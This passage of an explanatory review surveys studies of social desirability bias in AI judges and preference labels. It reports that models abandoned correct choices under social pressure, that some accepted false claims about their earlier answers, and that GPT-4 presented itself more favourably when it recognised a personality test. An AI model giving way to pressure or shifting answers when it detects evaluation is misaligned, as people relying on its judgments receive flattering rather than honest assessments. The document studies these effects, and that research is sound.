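After a model chose between two responses, Wu sometimes calmly told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to explain why. Nine of the fifteen models almost always noticed, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models noticed only by checking their earlier text. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still noticed nearly every time.

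Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed the model to change it, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time, so a model could abandon its choice without having lost track of it. The 91.4% figure covers thirteen models because a flaw in the procedure affected the other two.

That is a poor record for a judge, but a developer can avoid the problem by recording the judge's first answer and not challenging it. A human rater cannot forget her reviewer as easily. Wu's result is more worrying for systems in which models debate or question one another's judgments.

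### Socially desirable answers without a reputation

An AI judge may favour socially desirable answers even without being pressed. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which models answered a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average shift was very large, at 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

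Salecha and colleagues think the models were responding to signs that they were being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions together, which makes it less likely that the shift in its answers came only from longer prompts. Reversing the items' wording roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements explains at most part of it.

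All of these models are now old, and describing one's own personality is quite different from comparing two answers. A model trained on human text could have learned how people present themselves on such tests, which might explain the similarity to people. But Salecha and colleagues did not trace the bias to its source, and left the roles of training data and preference training to future research.

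The audit in *Two Wrongs, No Right* is closer to rating work. It compared labels from three small open models with existing human labels on six sets of tweets. In the abortion set, people labeled 67.5% of tweets as opposed, while the models labeled only 28% to 44% that way and put too many in the neutral category. On offensive language, one model, Zephyr, missed 73% of the tweets people had marked as offensive. On hate speech, another model, Mistral, flagged 60% of the tweets people had considered harmless.

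A developer who checked only the totals could miss such errors. Zephyr labeled 43% of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

The audit treats these patterns as social desirability bias, but some may be due to incompetence. A small model might call a tweet neutral because it cannot work out the tweet's position. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since the people who gave them may have concealed their own views. Even so, an AI judge with the same leaning towards neutrality might favour the balanced answer on assisted dying more often than people do.

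### Rewording the question for a model

No prompt in the audit helped every model on every task. A prompt that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 44% to 37%, further from the human figure, while asking it to reason first raised the estimate to 54%.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, found something similar with simulated survey respondents. They gave three models 5,441 invented profiles, with details such as age, race and party, and had the models answer ten questions from a large American election survey. The models gave socially approved answers more often than the real respondents had. Wording the questions neutrally and asking what "this respondent" would think brought two of the three models closer to the human results. Asking the models to be sincere or to analyze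 the questions carefully did not consistently help.

Most of these improvements were too unreliable to expect on other questions. The third-person wording did best when Chapala and colleagues tested it alone, reducing the lean towards approved answers in two of the models. On every question where they could identify an approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so a political lean could look just like social desirability bias.

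The simulations were meant to match people's survey answers, and some of those people may have been hiding their opinions. A simulation that matched the survey perfectly would reproduce any misreporting. The models' initial answers leaned further towards the socially approved ones than the human respondents' answers did, which suggests that the models added a bias to whatever was already in the human answers.

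AI judges have no job or reputation to protect, which removes one cause of misreporting, but they still give socially desirable answers. They may have learned some of this bias from human text and ratings, though these studies do not show how much. There is stronger evidence that they add errors of their own, because their labels and survey answers differed from people's in consistent directions.

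### What researchers have tested on preference labels

AI judges have been tested most directly, since Wu used real preference data, and the results are evidence against treating them as a simple replacement for people. Changing the conditions of the task has had the next most direct test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that displayed figures and training can shift people's preferences between routes in a game, so an experiment on anonymity could plausibly detect a shift too. The evidence that an audience itself changes answers comes from students' opinions.

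Randomized response is theoretically sound for preference labels, but Chowdhury and colleagues tested it on artificial data, and its success with people has been in surveys. The truth serum has worked on questions about recognition and as a reward for training models, but these uses are further from paying raters to compare responses. Strategyproof training is the least suited to this purpose because its guarantees concern people who want to influence the model.

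A developer with a limited budget should probably start by comparing anonymous and traceable labels on a few contested topics, because this is the only one of these methods that measures approval pressure directly. If the difference were only a point or two, she would have little reason to pay for the extra labels that randomized response needs or the bonuses that the truth serum needs.
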